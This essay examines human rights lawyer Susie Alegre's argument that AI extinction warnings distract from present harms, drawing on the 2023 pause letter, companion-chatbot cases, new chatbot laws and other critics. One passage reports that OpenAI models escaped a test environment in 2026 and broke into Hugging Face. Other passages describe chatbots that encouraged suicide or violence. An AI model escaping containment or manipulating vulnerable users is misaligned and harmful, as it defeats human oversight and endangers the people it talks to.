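# Susie Alegre on AI extinction warnings and present harms

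## What did the 2023 extinction warnings say, and what has Susie Alegre said about them?

Susie Alegre is an international human rights lawyer who writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people's rights. She argues that both apocalyptic and utopian hype about AI draws attention away from rights violations that existing law could address now. This is a version of the distraction argument, the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to present harms or delays action on them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms are the injuries and rights violations that AI systems already cause or contribute to. The debate over which deserves more attention intensified in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed two public warnings about advanced AI.

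### Two warnings in ten weeks

The pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March 2023. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human existence. It opens by warning that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The signatories complained that nobody was planning for such systems with the necessary care and that laboratories were instead in an "out-of-control race". Mila, a Quebec research institute, highlighted that phrase in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, which announced that its founder had signed.

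The Future of Life Institute's central request was that all AI labs "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and that the pause be "public and verifiable". On 31 March, the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not stop AI research in general or affect systems already on the market.

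The Decoder listed Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI among the business figures who signed. The researchers included the Turing Award winner Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. People could sign the letter without being much impressed by the systems of the day, as Marcus did.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released the extinction statement, a single sentence that DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) printed in full. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the statement was kept short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks,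 and a short text would show them how many others shared that concern.

Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, named Bengio again, along with Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but none from Meta did.

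The pause letter specifies who should act (the labs), what they should do, at what threshold and for how long. The extinction statement only ranks extinction risk among global priorities, so a signatory could favour any policy or none. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was more specific, calling for institutions and "global action" on the scale of the effort against nuclear war. He also named immediate risks, including misinformation and malicious use, and asked governments and industry to confront the threat to human existence as well. Even so, the objection the organisers heard most often was that the statement distracted from present-day harms. Volunteers who had helped draft the statement rejected this objection in TIME, arguing that ongoing and future problems "share a common core".

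### How Alegre came to write about AI

Alegre is a barrister, originally from the Isle of Man, and an associate of Garden Court Chambers in London. Her biography in IIEA's *Being Human in the Age of AI* lists Amnesty International, the European Union, the OSCE and the United Nations among the organisations she has worked for. Her work has included counter-terrorism and anti-corruption. She has also sat on the commission that controls Interpol's files, according to Atlantic Books' *Susie Alegre*. She is a senior fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank.

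Alegre turned to technology with the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a British company that collected personal data to predict and influence how people would vote. The scandal led to her book *Freedom to Think* (2022), a history of the legal freedoms around thought and the pressure on them. It also shaped how she reasons about technology. In *Siri, Tell Us About Human Rights and Robot Wrongs*, an episode of CIGI's Policy Prompt podcast, she recalled realising that it "doesn't really matter how the tech works or even if it works". To her, the question was whether anyone should be free to sell a service for manipulating voters. This reasoning gives her little cause to ask how capable AI may become, which may be part of why she hardly mentions the technical case for extinction risk.

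In her second book, *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs*, published on 2 May 2024, Alegre measures AI against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Its nine chapters discuss killer robots, sex robots, care robots, robot judges and robot writers, according to Rausch (2024) in *“Human Rights, Robot Wrongs” by Susie Alegre*. Reviewing the book for the New Statesman in *In defence of the new Luddism*, Wheeler (2024) took its purpose to be to dispel what Alegre calls a "tsunami of tech hype".

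She told the Observer that month, in an interview whose opening Practice Source reposted, that two events had prompted the book. The first was the arrival of ChatGPT and the talk that the world would no longer need human creators. The second was the suicide of a Belgian man after six weeks of intense exchanges with a chatbot, a case she connects with the right to life. Both date from early 2023, close to the pause letter. She gave the same two reasons, and no others, in Pondering AI's *Righting AI with Susie Alegre*. The "existential despair" of early 2023 in the book's first line was a writer's despair about the value of creative work.

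### Her remarks, from late 2023 to late 2024

Alegre first commented on AI apocalypse in late 2023, in a few short paragraphs for CIGI's *Can We Have Our AI Cake and Eat It Too?*, which also included answers from three other fellows and staff. She writes that headlines promise "an AI apocalypse one day" and a techno-utopia the next, which makes it hard for people to know what to think. She says that perhaps the most dangerous thing about current AI is "the hype designed to distract us from rational thinking". She does not explicitly call apocalyptic headlines hype, but that is the natural reading given the order of her paragraphs.

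The same piece contains her closest reference to the pause letter. She writes that tech leaders are calling for regulation, "some even for a pause in development", but that regulators act slowly, and companies use the time to embed their products until society depends on them. She is criticizing the delay there, and neither mocks nor endorses the pause. She does not object to the word safety or to thinking ahead. She ends by asking for "AI safety that reinforces our human rights, now and in the future", with advice from experts on safety and human rights instead of "the AI salesmen".

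Alegre is sharper in the book, where she writes that the problem was not the future apocalypse of "the so-called Godfathers of AI and their doom-monger friends" but the "immediate and thoughtless adoption of AI over art and humanity". The press uses "godfathers of AI" for Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio had both signed the extinction statement, and she very probably had them in mind. But her sentence is in the past tense and concerns art. She was describing what troubled her, with a jibe at people who were troubled by something else.

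Vass Bednar, a host of Policy Prompt, read that passage back to her on 12 September 2024 and asked why people are still haunted by dark scenarios set in the future. Bednar's co-host, Paul Samson, had just objected to lumping godfathers and companies together. He said that a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) escaping human values is a very different scenario from AI becoming very good at surveillance. Alegre told Bednar that hype makes AI look magical and therefore inevitable. She said there is also "a bit of a sleight of hand and this distraction", because it suits companies to put AI into everything without anyone looking closely at what that means. Then she took up Samson's point and said that AI is many different things, each with its own risks and benefits. Oddly, her reply to a question about doom did not address extinction.

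In an interview on Pondering AI, the host, Kimberly Nevala, asked Alegre whether the push for new AI regulation was "obfuscating current harms and bias". Alegre answered more narrowly that the argument for an international body and an international convention to manage AI's risks "absolutely is obfuscation". She later complained that such discussions push people into being "for or against AI", when the sensible reply is to ask which AI, for what purpose and in what circumstances. The interview page is undated, but the recording is almost certainly from December 2024. Alegre mentions a lawsuit filed "earlier this week" against Character.AI over a chatbot that seemed to suggest to a child that he might murder his parents for limiting his screen time, and families filed that suit in Texas that month.

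She also asked for "a really hard pause in certain areas". In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute wanted to halt the training of future models and leave products on the market alone, whereas Alegre wants to halt some of those products. She suggested, for instance, that legislators could ban the sale of AI companions to children, or to everyone. When Bednar asked in the Policy Prompt episode why people are so quick to say that nobody can ban or pause AI, she answered, "I think it comes from money." On that point she is closer to the letter's signatories than to most of their opponents.

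### Attention, delay and responsibility

Alegre runs together three claims that a reader can accept or reject separately.

One of her arguments is that hype diverts attention. She uses the phrase "designed to distract us" in the CIGI piece and "sleight of hand" in the podcast. With both phrases she alleges that the distraction is deliberate, but she offers no evidence of intent beyond the fact that companies benefit. She also attributes distraction to things other than talk of extinction. When Samson asked her why governments show so little urgency about fully autonomous weapons, she guessed that "maybe it has something to do with our distraction", though she added that this was "not founded in research". She was referring to an overload of bad news and a public that feels powerless.

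Alegre also argues, in much more exact terms, that calls for grand new rules delay the use of existing ones. She told Pondering AI that asking for a global convention falsely implies that AI is at present "a law free zone", and "kicks the can down the road" by suggesting that governments must settle everything before they can act on anything. She also doubts that states could agree on or enforce such a convention in the present climate. In The Evolving Leader's *Being Human in the Age of AI with Susie Alegre*, also from 2024, she said the story that law is too slow for technology can "distract us from applying the law and regulation as it exists". In Humanism Now's *Susie Alegre on the Algorithmic Assault on Human Rights*, she said that Britain should fund its existing equality and human rights regulator "rather than creating something new" with people who are excited about AI and have no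 experience of rights abuses.

Alegre's claim about delay applies to the extinction warnings only if people who fear extinction go on to demand global institutions and let national law wait in the meantime. That may well happen, but Alegre has not argued that it does. The one-sentence extinction statement proposes no convention or agency, although Hendrycks's press release leans that way, and the pause letter demanded immediate action. Alegre also said that new global machinery controlled by people who sell AI "is not the whole answer", which is much milder than "obfuscation". She does not object to international rules as such, since she wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

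Alegre also claims that responsibility shifts from makers to machines. Nevala had suggested that companies use their chatbots' human-like manner as "a front for abdicating liability", and Alegre agreed. She said talk of robot rights "is a way of saying we don't have control over these things", so that whatever they do is "not our problem anymore". On Policy Prompt, she drew a comparison with her dog. The dog is sentient, but if it injures someone in the park, its owner ends up in court.

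All of these comments concern robot rights, and Alegre does not connect them to the extinction warnings in these interviews. A reader may suspect the same manoeuvre in the warnings, since executives who warn of uncontrollable AI also describe their product as something with a will of its own. But the warnings could as easily work against the executives, because one who has signed a public warning about a danger will find it hard to claim ignorance of it later.

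### Does she reject the extinction statement?

Her objection to the extinction statement is inferred from these wider remarks. She does not name the statement or the pause letter, or discuss superintelligence, in the CIGI piece, on Policy Prompt or on Pondering AI. The passages that reviewers quote from her book do not mention them either. The closest is a line among Goodreads' *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs Quotes*, where she complains that people treat generative AI as a "hyperintelligent magical being that deserves reverence". She is writing there about lawyers and judges who trust a tool that gets the law wrong. The inference is still fair, because someone who writes of "doom-monger friends" is unlikely to have wanted to sign the statement.

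Alegre never says in these remarks that extinction is improbable. When she said the apocalypse was "not the problem", she was ranking worries, and a person could think extinction quite possible and still believe that companies exploit the fear of it. Her tone does suggest doubt, as does her habit of calling language models "word predictor machines", which she did on The Evolving Leader. But in that interview she also took one kind of loss of control seriously. She described military thought experiments in which an autonomous weapon stops responding and "turns on the deployer itself", and said this prospect was "just around the corner".

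Alegre also has large fears of her own. *The end of the world as we know it* (2024), a review in The Freethinker, called her "not a total catastrophist" but accused her of hyperbole. It cited her warning that with AI in art and music "we lose what it means to be human entirely", which would be a catastrophe that people survived.

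## Which present harms does she put first, and can existing law deal with them?

In interviews, Alegre repeatedly discusses companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends, partners or confidants. She told the Pondering AI podcast that their spread surprised her when she was researching *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs*. One of her biggest worries is that people are becoming dependent on AI, emotionally and otherwise, without having thought about it. She believes the law can deal with much of this, and her argument starts with the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which courts can rarely enforce directly.

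### From a declaration to a duty

Alegre uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an inventory. It includes the rights to life, liberty, privacy, education and health, as well as artists' rights in their work. She argues that starting from this list changes the question from how to control AI to what about human beings needs protecting. She admits that people relying on the declaration "might struggle to enforce it directly in a court of law". Its legal force comes from the treaties and national laws that states later built on it.

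Her usual example is Britain, where the Human Rights Act gives effect to most of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty mainly about civil and political rights. Courts must interpret other laws consistently with the Act as far as they can, and public bodies must comply with it in whatever they do. The Act therefore binds an immigration department whether software or clerks sort its applicants. An applicant who thinks the decision violated her rights can ask for judicial review, in which a court decides whether the public body acted lawfully. However, the Act omits much of the Declaration, including a general right to health and the artists' moral rights.

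Human rights law is harder to apply to companies because it mainly binds states. Alegre relies on states' positive obligations, which are duties to act to protect people's rights, including against private companies. On Policy Prompt she illustrated this with the case of a woman in Bucharest who was attacked by a pack of stray dogs, suffered life-changing injuries and later died. The dogs had no owner, but the European Court of Human Rights held Romania responsible because the authorities had known about the danger and failed to deal with it. Alegre compares tech companies to the dogs, and she doubts that any government can still say it is unaware of the risks.

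The analogy shows that a state can violate rights by doing nothing, but it settles less than she suggests. Whether a state has violated rights this way depends largely on what its government knew and could reasonably have done, and the Strasbourg court usually leaves governments a wide choice of means. A ruling that Britain had failed to protect children from chatbots would not oblige Parliament to ban them, because age checks might be enough. The reasoning is also not limited to harms that have already happened.

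Alegre concludes that AI is not the "law free zone" that calls for a global regulator imply, and that getting anyone to apply the law is the harder problem. In The Breaker's *‘Freedom of thought is freedom from manipulation’*, she said "the real gap is access to justice". Whether people can bring a case depends on where they live, what it costs and what they risk by losing. She told Humanism Now that the best regulatory framework in the world changes nothing if nobody funds the regulator. Brunel University's *AI*, a commentary on automated decisions, supports both points. Many relevant laws already exist, so it is unclear how much a new human right would add, but those laws "can become hollow" without enforcement.

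She also wants the people who design and sell AI to be liable for what it does, and thinks criminal liability would focus their minds better than fines. On Policy Prompt she described the man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, planning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. At his sentencing hearing in 2023, the prosecutor read out messages in which his AI girlfriend had praised and encouraged him. A human girlfriend who sent those messages might have been prosecuted too. Alegre asks who is responsible for what a chatbot says, and settling that seems to require more than enforcing existing law.

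Her other examples differ in how much new law they need. For sexual deepfakes (AI-generated sexual images of real people who have not consented), she thinks existing criminal law may have gaps and that legislators can simply create an offence. Rausch names two victims from the book, Rana Ayyub in India and Noelle Martin in Australia, and notes how quickly Australia legislated. The ban she wants on fully autonomous weapons would need a new agreement between states, and she concedes that an enforceable one would be very hard to get. She also warns against the delusion that machines are infallible. British courts showed the harm this can do when they convicted more than 900 people of theft and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on data from the Post Office's faulty Horizon system. Elkington's *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* examines whether Parliament had made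 this possible by repealing a rule on computer evidence. If so, the country already had the right law and repealed it. Alegre also writes that AI "feeds on exploited labour". That would cover the working conditions of content moderators, who look at violent and abusive material so that users don't have to. Employment law is the obvious tool for dealing with those conditions.

### The Belgian case

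The Belgian man whose suicide helped prompt Alegre's book was in his thirties, and the press called him Pierre to protect his two young children. He had become extremely anxious about climate change and found comfort in talking to a chatbot named ELIZA, which ran on GPT-J, an open-source language model from the research group EleutherAI. "Without these conversations with the chatbot, my husband would still be here," his widow said, according to The Brussels Times.

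Alegre wrote in *Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection* (2024) that by the end Pierre was romantically dependent on the chatbot and believed that only AI could save the planet. Some of the chatbot's messages seemed to present it as a rival to his wife. Alegre compares this with coercive control, in which someone isolates and dominates their partner. Some countries treat that as a crime when one person does it to another.

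She says the rights at stake go well beyond privacy. International human rights law deals with suicide under the right to life, so a state may have duties to guard against it. She also invokes freedom of thought, which she says protects people from having to reveal their thoughts, from manipulation, and from punishment for thoughts alone. This right is absolute, so a government cannot justify violating it by citing a competing public benefit, which makes the argument powerful if it applies. But courts have rarely had to decide what counts as manipulating a thought, and Alegre's test is very broad. She told The Breaker that anything that "purports to be a replacement for human interaction" crosses the line.

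It is uncertain how much the chatbot contributed to Pierre's death, and Alegre called its contribution "debatable" on Policy Prompt. According to a reader's translation, *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, the Belgian newspaper De Standaard tried the same technology and concluded that it can encourage suicide, but this cannot establish what happened to Pierre. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) call such deaths "sentinel events", meaning that they reveal plausible ways serious harm could occur without proving that companion chatbots generally cause it.

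That may be enough for a positive obligation, since a state must respond to serious risks it knows about, even without proof. Belgium would have had a fair defence in early 2023, when hardly anyone had heard of such a case, but governments can't plausibly use that defence now.

Alegre proposes a ban on selling AI "designed to replace human emotional relationships", with heavy penalties for companies that try to get round it. A boy at one of her events asked why nobody just bans AI girlfriends, and she thought it was a good question. She has no faith in guardrails because she thinks the harm lies in presenting a machine as a substitute for people, whatever it is programmed not to say. She cites as a precedent the European ban on subliminal advertising, which legislators passed without waiting for proof that such advertising worked.

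On the harm that seems to trouble her most, Alegre would rather have a new statute than wait for the courts to apply existing law. This is slightly surprising from someone who says the law already exists, but she has always allowed for narrow new laws, so she isn't contradicting herself. In the same article she writes that European data protection law and the European Union's AI Act may already call the legality of companion chatbots into question, and that Italy's data protection authority has taken steps against them. But she expects that settling the question could take "lengthy and costly litigation". The AI Act may also be less help than she hoped, since Fraser and colleagues describe companion chatbots as a "low-risk" application under it, with only basic transparency duties.

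Jacob Mchangama, who has written a history of free speech, prefers labels to bans. In comments to the news agency AFP that The Future of Free Speech reprinted, he warned against giving governments free rein to suppress "even synthetic speech". He thought the safest option for now was to require companies to disclose when someone is dealing with a machine.

### Lawsuits, new rules and a bankruptcy

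When Alegre published her article in December 2024, American families were already suing Character.AI. Megan Garcia had sued that year after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) writes that Garcia alleged a manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. She was able to bring her case without a new AI statute or a human rights treaty. The parties settled in January 2026, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), and the court had dismissed the case by the end of October. A settlement can compensate a family, but it leaves no ruling on liability for other families to rely on. Kentucky's attorney general has also accused the company of failing to get verifiable parental consent for children under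 13, and of using minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model.

Alegre had predicted on Pondering AI that individual cases would "call the alarm" and focus legislators' minds, and they did. Between August and November 2025, Australia, California and New York introduced enforceable rules. Fraser and colleagues report that victims' parents and lawyers contributed to the two American laws.

New York requires providers to tell users at the start of a conversation, and again every three hours, that they are talking to a chatbot. Providers must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. California also requires crisis referrals and reasonable measures to keep chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors, and lets injured users sue for damages. Its law took effect on 1 January 2026, and from 2027 companies must report annually on their crisis referrals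 and safety protocols, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*.

Australia is stricter about access. Providers there must assess how likely their systems are to generate restricted material, such as content about self-harm. Where the risk is high, they must check users' ages and control access. The maximum penalty is 49.9 million Australian dollars. The industry drafted these rules as a code under the Online Safety Act of 2021, and an existing regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, approves and enforces it. This is close to Alegre's proposal to use the institutions a country already has and fill one specific gap. UTS reports that in March 2026 the Commissioner found that four companion services, including Character.AI, lacked meaningful age checks and failed to direct users who raised suicide or self-harm to human help. Around 200,000 Australian children had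 used an AI companion.

Britain had an Online Safety Act too, but it did not cover every chatbot. In February 2026 the government said it would "shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers follow the Act's duties on illegal content. In March it began a consultation that asked, among other things, whether children need new restrictions on chatbots. The Human Rights Act, in force throughout this period, gave people grounds to argue that the state should protect them, but it put no direct duty on private chatbot companies.

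None of these places adopted Alegre's general ban. According to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, California's governor vetoed a bill in 2025 to protect minors from manipulative features, though the state Senate has since passed a moratorium on companion chatbots in toys. According to Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), legislatures across the United States introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law. Some of this legislation requires companies to prevent their chatbots from simulating romance with children, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Such a rule bans part of what Alegre objects to but still allows companies to sell the product.

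Fraser and colleagues doubt that labels will achieve much, because people can grow deeply attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine. This supports Alegre's position over Mchangama's. But Fraser and colleagues also find that companion chatbots often complement human relationships instead of replacing them, and that loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use. They propose an open-ended duty of care for providers, on top of age checks and content rules, which seems a better fit for a product that helps some adults and endangers others.

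Character.AI then filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) confirms. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The lawsuits probably hurt the company, but there is no good evidence that they caused the bankruptcy.

The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia intervened in the bankruptcy. Jones reports that in a filing of 20 November they asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had ordered companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data. One of those orders, from 2022, concerned children's data. Vass Bednar had wanted to ask Alegre about this remedy,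 called algorithmic disgorgement, on Policy Prompt, but only brought it up after Alegre had left. The example would have suited Alegre's argument well, since officials in the bankruptcy were trying to use ordinary consumer law against an AI model itself.

They may not succeed. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2 December 2026), the company said that a firm called Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million and would keep it running. The accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer, but the AI models and adults' chat histories will. Jones points out that deleting children's chats does not prove that a model trained on them retains nothing. The court scheduled its hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. If the judge approves the sale, the product Alegre wanted to ban will remain available despite the lawsuits,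 the new statutes and the bankruptcy of the company that made it.

Existing law allowed a bereaved family to obtain a settlement and gave state officials a legal basis to act, and companies tightened their policies while cases were pending. All of this happened after children had died. Governments had to write new rules to require age checks and crisis referrals in advance, although Australia could do so under an existing statute.

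### Helpless humans?

The Freethinker's reviewer finds Alegre's whole approach condescending and accuses her of "a very diminished notion of human agency", in which institutions such as the Strasbourg court impose regulation from above to protect "helpless humans from the machines". The reviewer also calls her outlook deterministic, arguing that society decides how technology develops and that the real remedy is to stop organising society around corporate profit.

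The charge of determinism is unfair. Alegre told Policy Prompt that the story of AI as global and unstoppable seems designed "to make us just sit down and let it roll over us", that people need to resist it, and that she was "trying to give people back agency". In her article on companion chatbots, she wrote that "as individuals, we can still say no", and asked legislators to support that refusal. Ordinary people also shape rights law. The Strasbourg judges ruled on Bucharest's dogs because a family brought the case, and bereaved parents helped shape the chatbot laws in New York and California.

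The reviewer has a better point about adults. Fraser and colleagues cite research showing that users typically know they are not talking to a person, and that they decide for themselves what these relationships mean, within the limits of the product's design. Alegre insists that she is not passing moral judgment on them, but a complete ban on sales would take the choice away from adults who value their chatbots as well as from those who come to harm. The objection is much weaker for children, whom legislators have mainly set out to protect.

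## How does her view compare with other objections to extinction warnings?

When Alegre wrote about an AI apocalypse for CIGI at the end of 2023, researchers and campaigners had already been arguing for months that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. Some of them go much further than she does, and several would disagree with her about what to do.

The pause letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that described language models as systems that string words together without understanding them. On 31 March 2023, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, published a statement rejecting the letter. On 30 May, the day the extinction statement came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) answered it in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the website of fast.ai, Howard's research group. Richards, Agüera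 y Arcas and colleagues, a group of four AI researchers, then argued in a longer essay for the magazine Noema, *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, that extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely.

Human rights organisations objected too. In November 2023, after Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park, David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty International criticised the summit's agenda in *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, published by PoliticsHome. In 2024, Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights, published *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, and Just Security published *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, an essay by human rights advocates.

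| | Extinction by AI | Attention | Who gains | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alegre | Never calls it improbable | Hype distracts | Companies selling AI | Enforce existing law, add narrow bans |
| Gebru and colleagues | Hypothetical | Fantasy distracts | Future of Life Institute supporters, according to Mitchell | Compulsory transparency, liability for builders |
| Lazar and colleagues | Possible, not urgent | Should go first to urgent risks | Industry leaders who signed | Institutions for present and future risks |
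| Richards and colleagues | "Extremely unlikely" | Finite | No accusation | Research and rules on known harms |
| Amnesty, in PoliticsHome | Calls the talk alarmist | Summit neglected present harms | The tech industry | Binding national and global rules |
| Access Now | "Will never materialize" | Regulators' energy drains away | Industry, which avoids strong rules | UN norms, bans on some uses |
| Just Security | Gives no estimate | Safety talk distracts | The architects of AI | Existing standards, liability, red lines |

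### Could it happen?

Access Now's campaigners are the most certain that AI could not cause human extinction. They write of "science fiction risks that will never materialize" but give no argument for "never". Global Partners Digital, another human rights group, was more careful. In *What would a human rights-based approach to AI governance look like?* (2023), its staff called both utopia and apocalypse unlikely.

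Richards and colleagues argue that AI does not at present do any of the three things by which species have wiped out others: competing for resources, hunting or over-consuming them, or changing the environment they live in. It cannot hunt anyone, its carbon emissions are tiny compared with those of construction and transport, and it depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres. A superintelligence would presumably notice that it needs people. It could do without them only after someone had automated everything from mining to chip factories, which would take major advances in robotics. Each step would be a "checkpoint" where humans could see the danger and intervene.

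They add that intelligence does not decide which species survives. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants is thought to have helped kill off three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. This is less comforting than they seem to think, since it suggests that a species can help cause a mass extinction without intending to.

The argument depends mostly on the checkpoints, which only work if people act on what they see. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) recounts that OpenAI later acknowledged an internal team had spotted an agent from the experiment on the internet in May, weeks before the break-in. One company's lapse is much smaller than a whole world ignoring fully automated mines and factories,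 but it makes the essay's assurance that "we will know in advance" less comforting than it was in 2023.

Lazar and colleagues leave open how likely extinction is, and grant that the progress of 2023 may have made it more likely. They argue that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives who signed the warning should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments. If the danger instead depends on a scientific advance that nobody can predict, they argue, other harms are more urgent. This leaves out anyone who thinks the danger is perhaps ten years off and that preparing for it will take about as long.

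They also argue that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI could, and much sooner. Alegre doesn't make this point in her remarks on apocalypse, but it would suit her argument because the law can hold a human culprit responsible.

### Too little attention to go round

Most of these writers assume that attention is scarce. Richards and colleagues argue for it, saying that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, funders have to choose, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. They then claim that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Scarcity alone can't support that claim, because time spent on facial recognition also leaves less time for work on runaway AI.

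Their better evidence is an example of two conflicting aims. Restricting the public release of AI models makes sense to someone who fears that a model might escape human control, but it could also make AI systems less transparent and help a few companies keep a monopoly.

Alegre has no theory of this kind. Her view is closest to a remark by Sarah Myers West, the AI Now Institute's managing director, who also stresses enforcement. In the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, Myers West complained that the pause letter's focus on long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

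Amnesty had a concrete case in the Bletchley summit, where twenty-eight governments signed a declaration. Nolan and Maryam wrote in PoliticsHome that no human rights groups were in the room, that the guests came overwhelmingly from a narrow part of the AI industry, and that the few invitations to civil society arrived at the last minute. They also feared that Britain's new AI Safety Institute would neglect present risks to study long-term ones from the most advanced models, and would test systems for technical performance without measuring their effect on rights. Because a summit has a fixed number of seats, the guest list is better evidence of displacement than general complaints about headlines. But Nolan and Maryam also praised the American executive order of the same week for dealing with AI in housing, policing, health care and work.

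### Who profits from the warnings?

Alegre says companies benefit when people are distracted, and hints that they intend it. Lazar and colleagues describe how companies might benefit. The industry leaders who signed the extinction statement had also called for regulation of future rogue systems, and the rules they proposed would further entrench their own power. They would profit from creating the danger and then ask to be put in charge of controlling it. This accusation is more precise than Alegre's and easier to check against what the companies lobby for.

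Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", named a different beneficiary. In the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said the pause letter promoted a set of priorities that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. She added that ignoring harms already under way was a privilege some people didn't have.

Access Now extends the charge to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Access Now's staff describe a "billionaire-backed" community whose advocacy groups, often with "future" in their names, turn public attention towards speculative risks. They say this suits companies that want to avoid strong regulation. That may be true, but the Future of Life Institute was asking those companies to stop training their best models, and it is hard to see what the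 companies would gain if governments agreed. Alegre does not make this charge against effective altruists in her remarks on apocalypse, which keeps her case simpler.

Richards and colleagues think most of the researchers raising the alarm are sincere but haven't considered the side effects, and they accuse no one of bad faith. Three of the four critics work at Mila, the institute whose founder signed both warnings, and the fourth is a vice president at Google.

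Jeni Tennison, another contributor to the CIGI feature, asks more broadly who wins and loses from AI itself. By default, she writes, the winners will be big technology companies, employers that monitor their staff, governments and people who are already privileged, at the expense of creators and of workers in "data-labelling sweatshops". Alegre worries about the same workers and artists, but she mostly looks for violated rights and who is responsible for them. Tennison wants to put AI and its data under democratic control. She judges AI by whether the least advantaged people benefit, so a lawful use could still fail her test.

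### Old law, new law or a treaty

Just Security's contributors come closest to Alegre's legal position. They see "no need to reinvent the wheel", because human rights treaties already cover privacy, discrimination, free expression and much else, and AI often only adds speed and scale to familiar violations. They also want compulsory transparency, enforceable liability and areas of life where AI is unwelcome. They call their approach neo-Luddite, and the New Statesman gave its review of Alegre's book a similar label.

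Gebru and colleagues also want builders to answer for what their systems produce. They would make companies document and disclose their training data and model design, which Alegre stresses less. She goes further than they do in favouring criminal liability. She would also ban the sale of companion chatbots, which none of these other writers proposes.

The disagreement is sharpest over treaties. Alegre dismissed the argument for an international convention on AI as obfuscation, but Amnesty wanted one. In PoliticsHome, Nolan and Maryam put their hopes in a binding convention that the Council of Europe was drafting, and accused Britain and the United States of weakening it by trying to leave out the private sector. They saw the summit as a distraction from the serious work of the treaty. States adopted the convention in 2024, and Access Now said it had so many exemptions that it made "a mockery"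 of protecting rights. That criticism gives some support to Alegre's doubts about what states will agree to. Access Now drew a different lesson, and asked the UN to define and prohibit the uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights.

The CIGI feature contains the most direct contrast with Alegre. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs CIGI's Global AI Risk Initiative, shares her anger at the companies. He calls it one of the great injustices of our time that a few people in a handful of firms make decisions that could affect billions. But he wants governments to stop anyone from developing a potentially catastrophic system until someone has shown that it is reliably safe, and to agree internationally on a process for handling the greatest risks. He would leave many kinds of AI with little or no regulation.

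Alegre's remedies mostly work by holding someone responsible for an injury. A court can do that after a chatbot harms a child, but it could not compensate anyone after an extinction. Anyone who takes that risk seriously therefore needs something like Cass-Beggs's requirement for permission in advance. Susan Aaronson, the fourth contributor, takes an approach closer to Alegre's. She suggests that the American securities regulator could require companies to tell investors how they obtain and use the data behind their AI, as it already requires disclosures about cyber theft.

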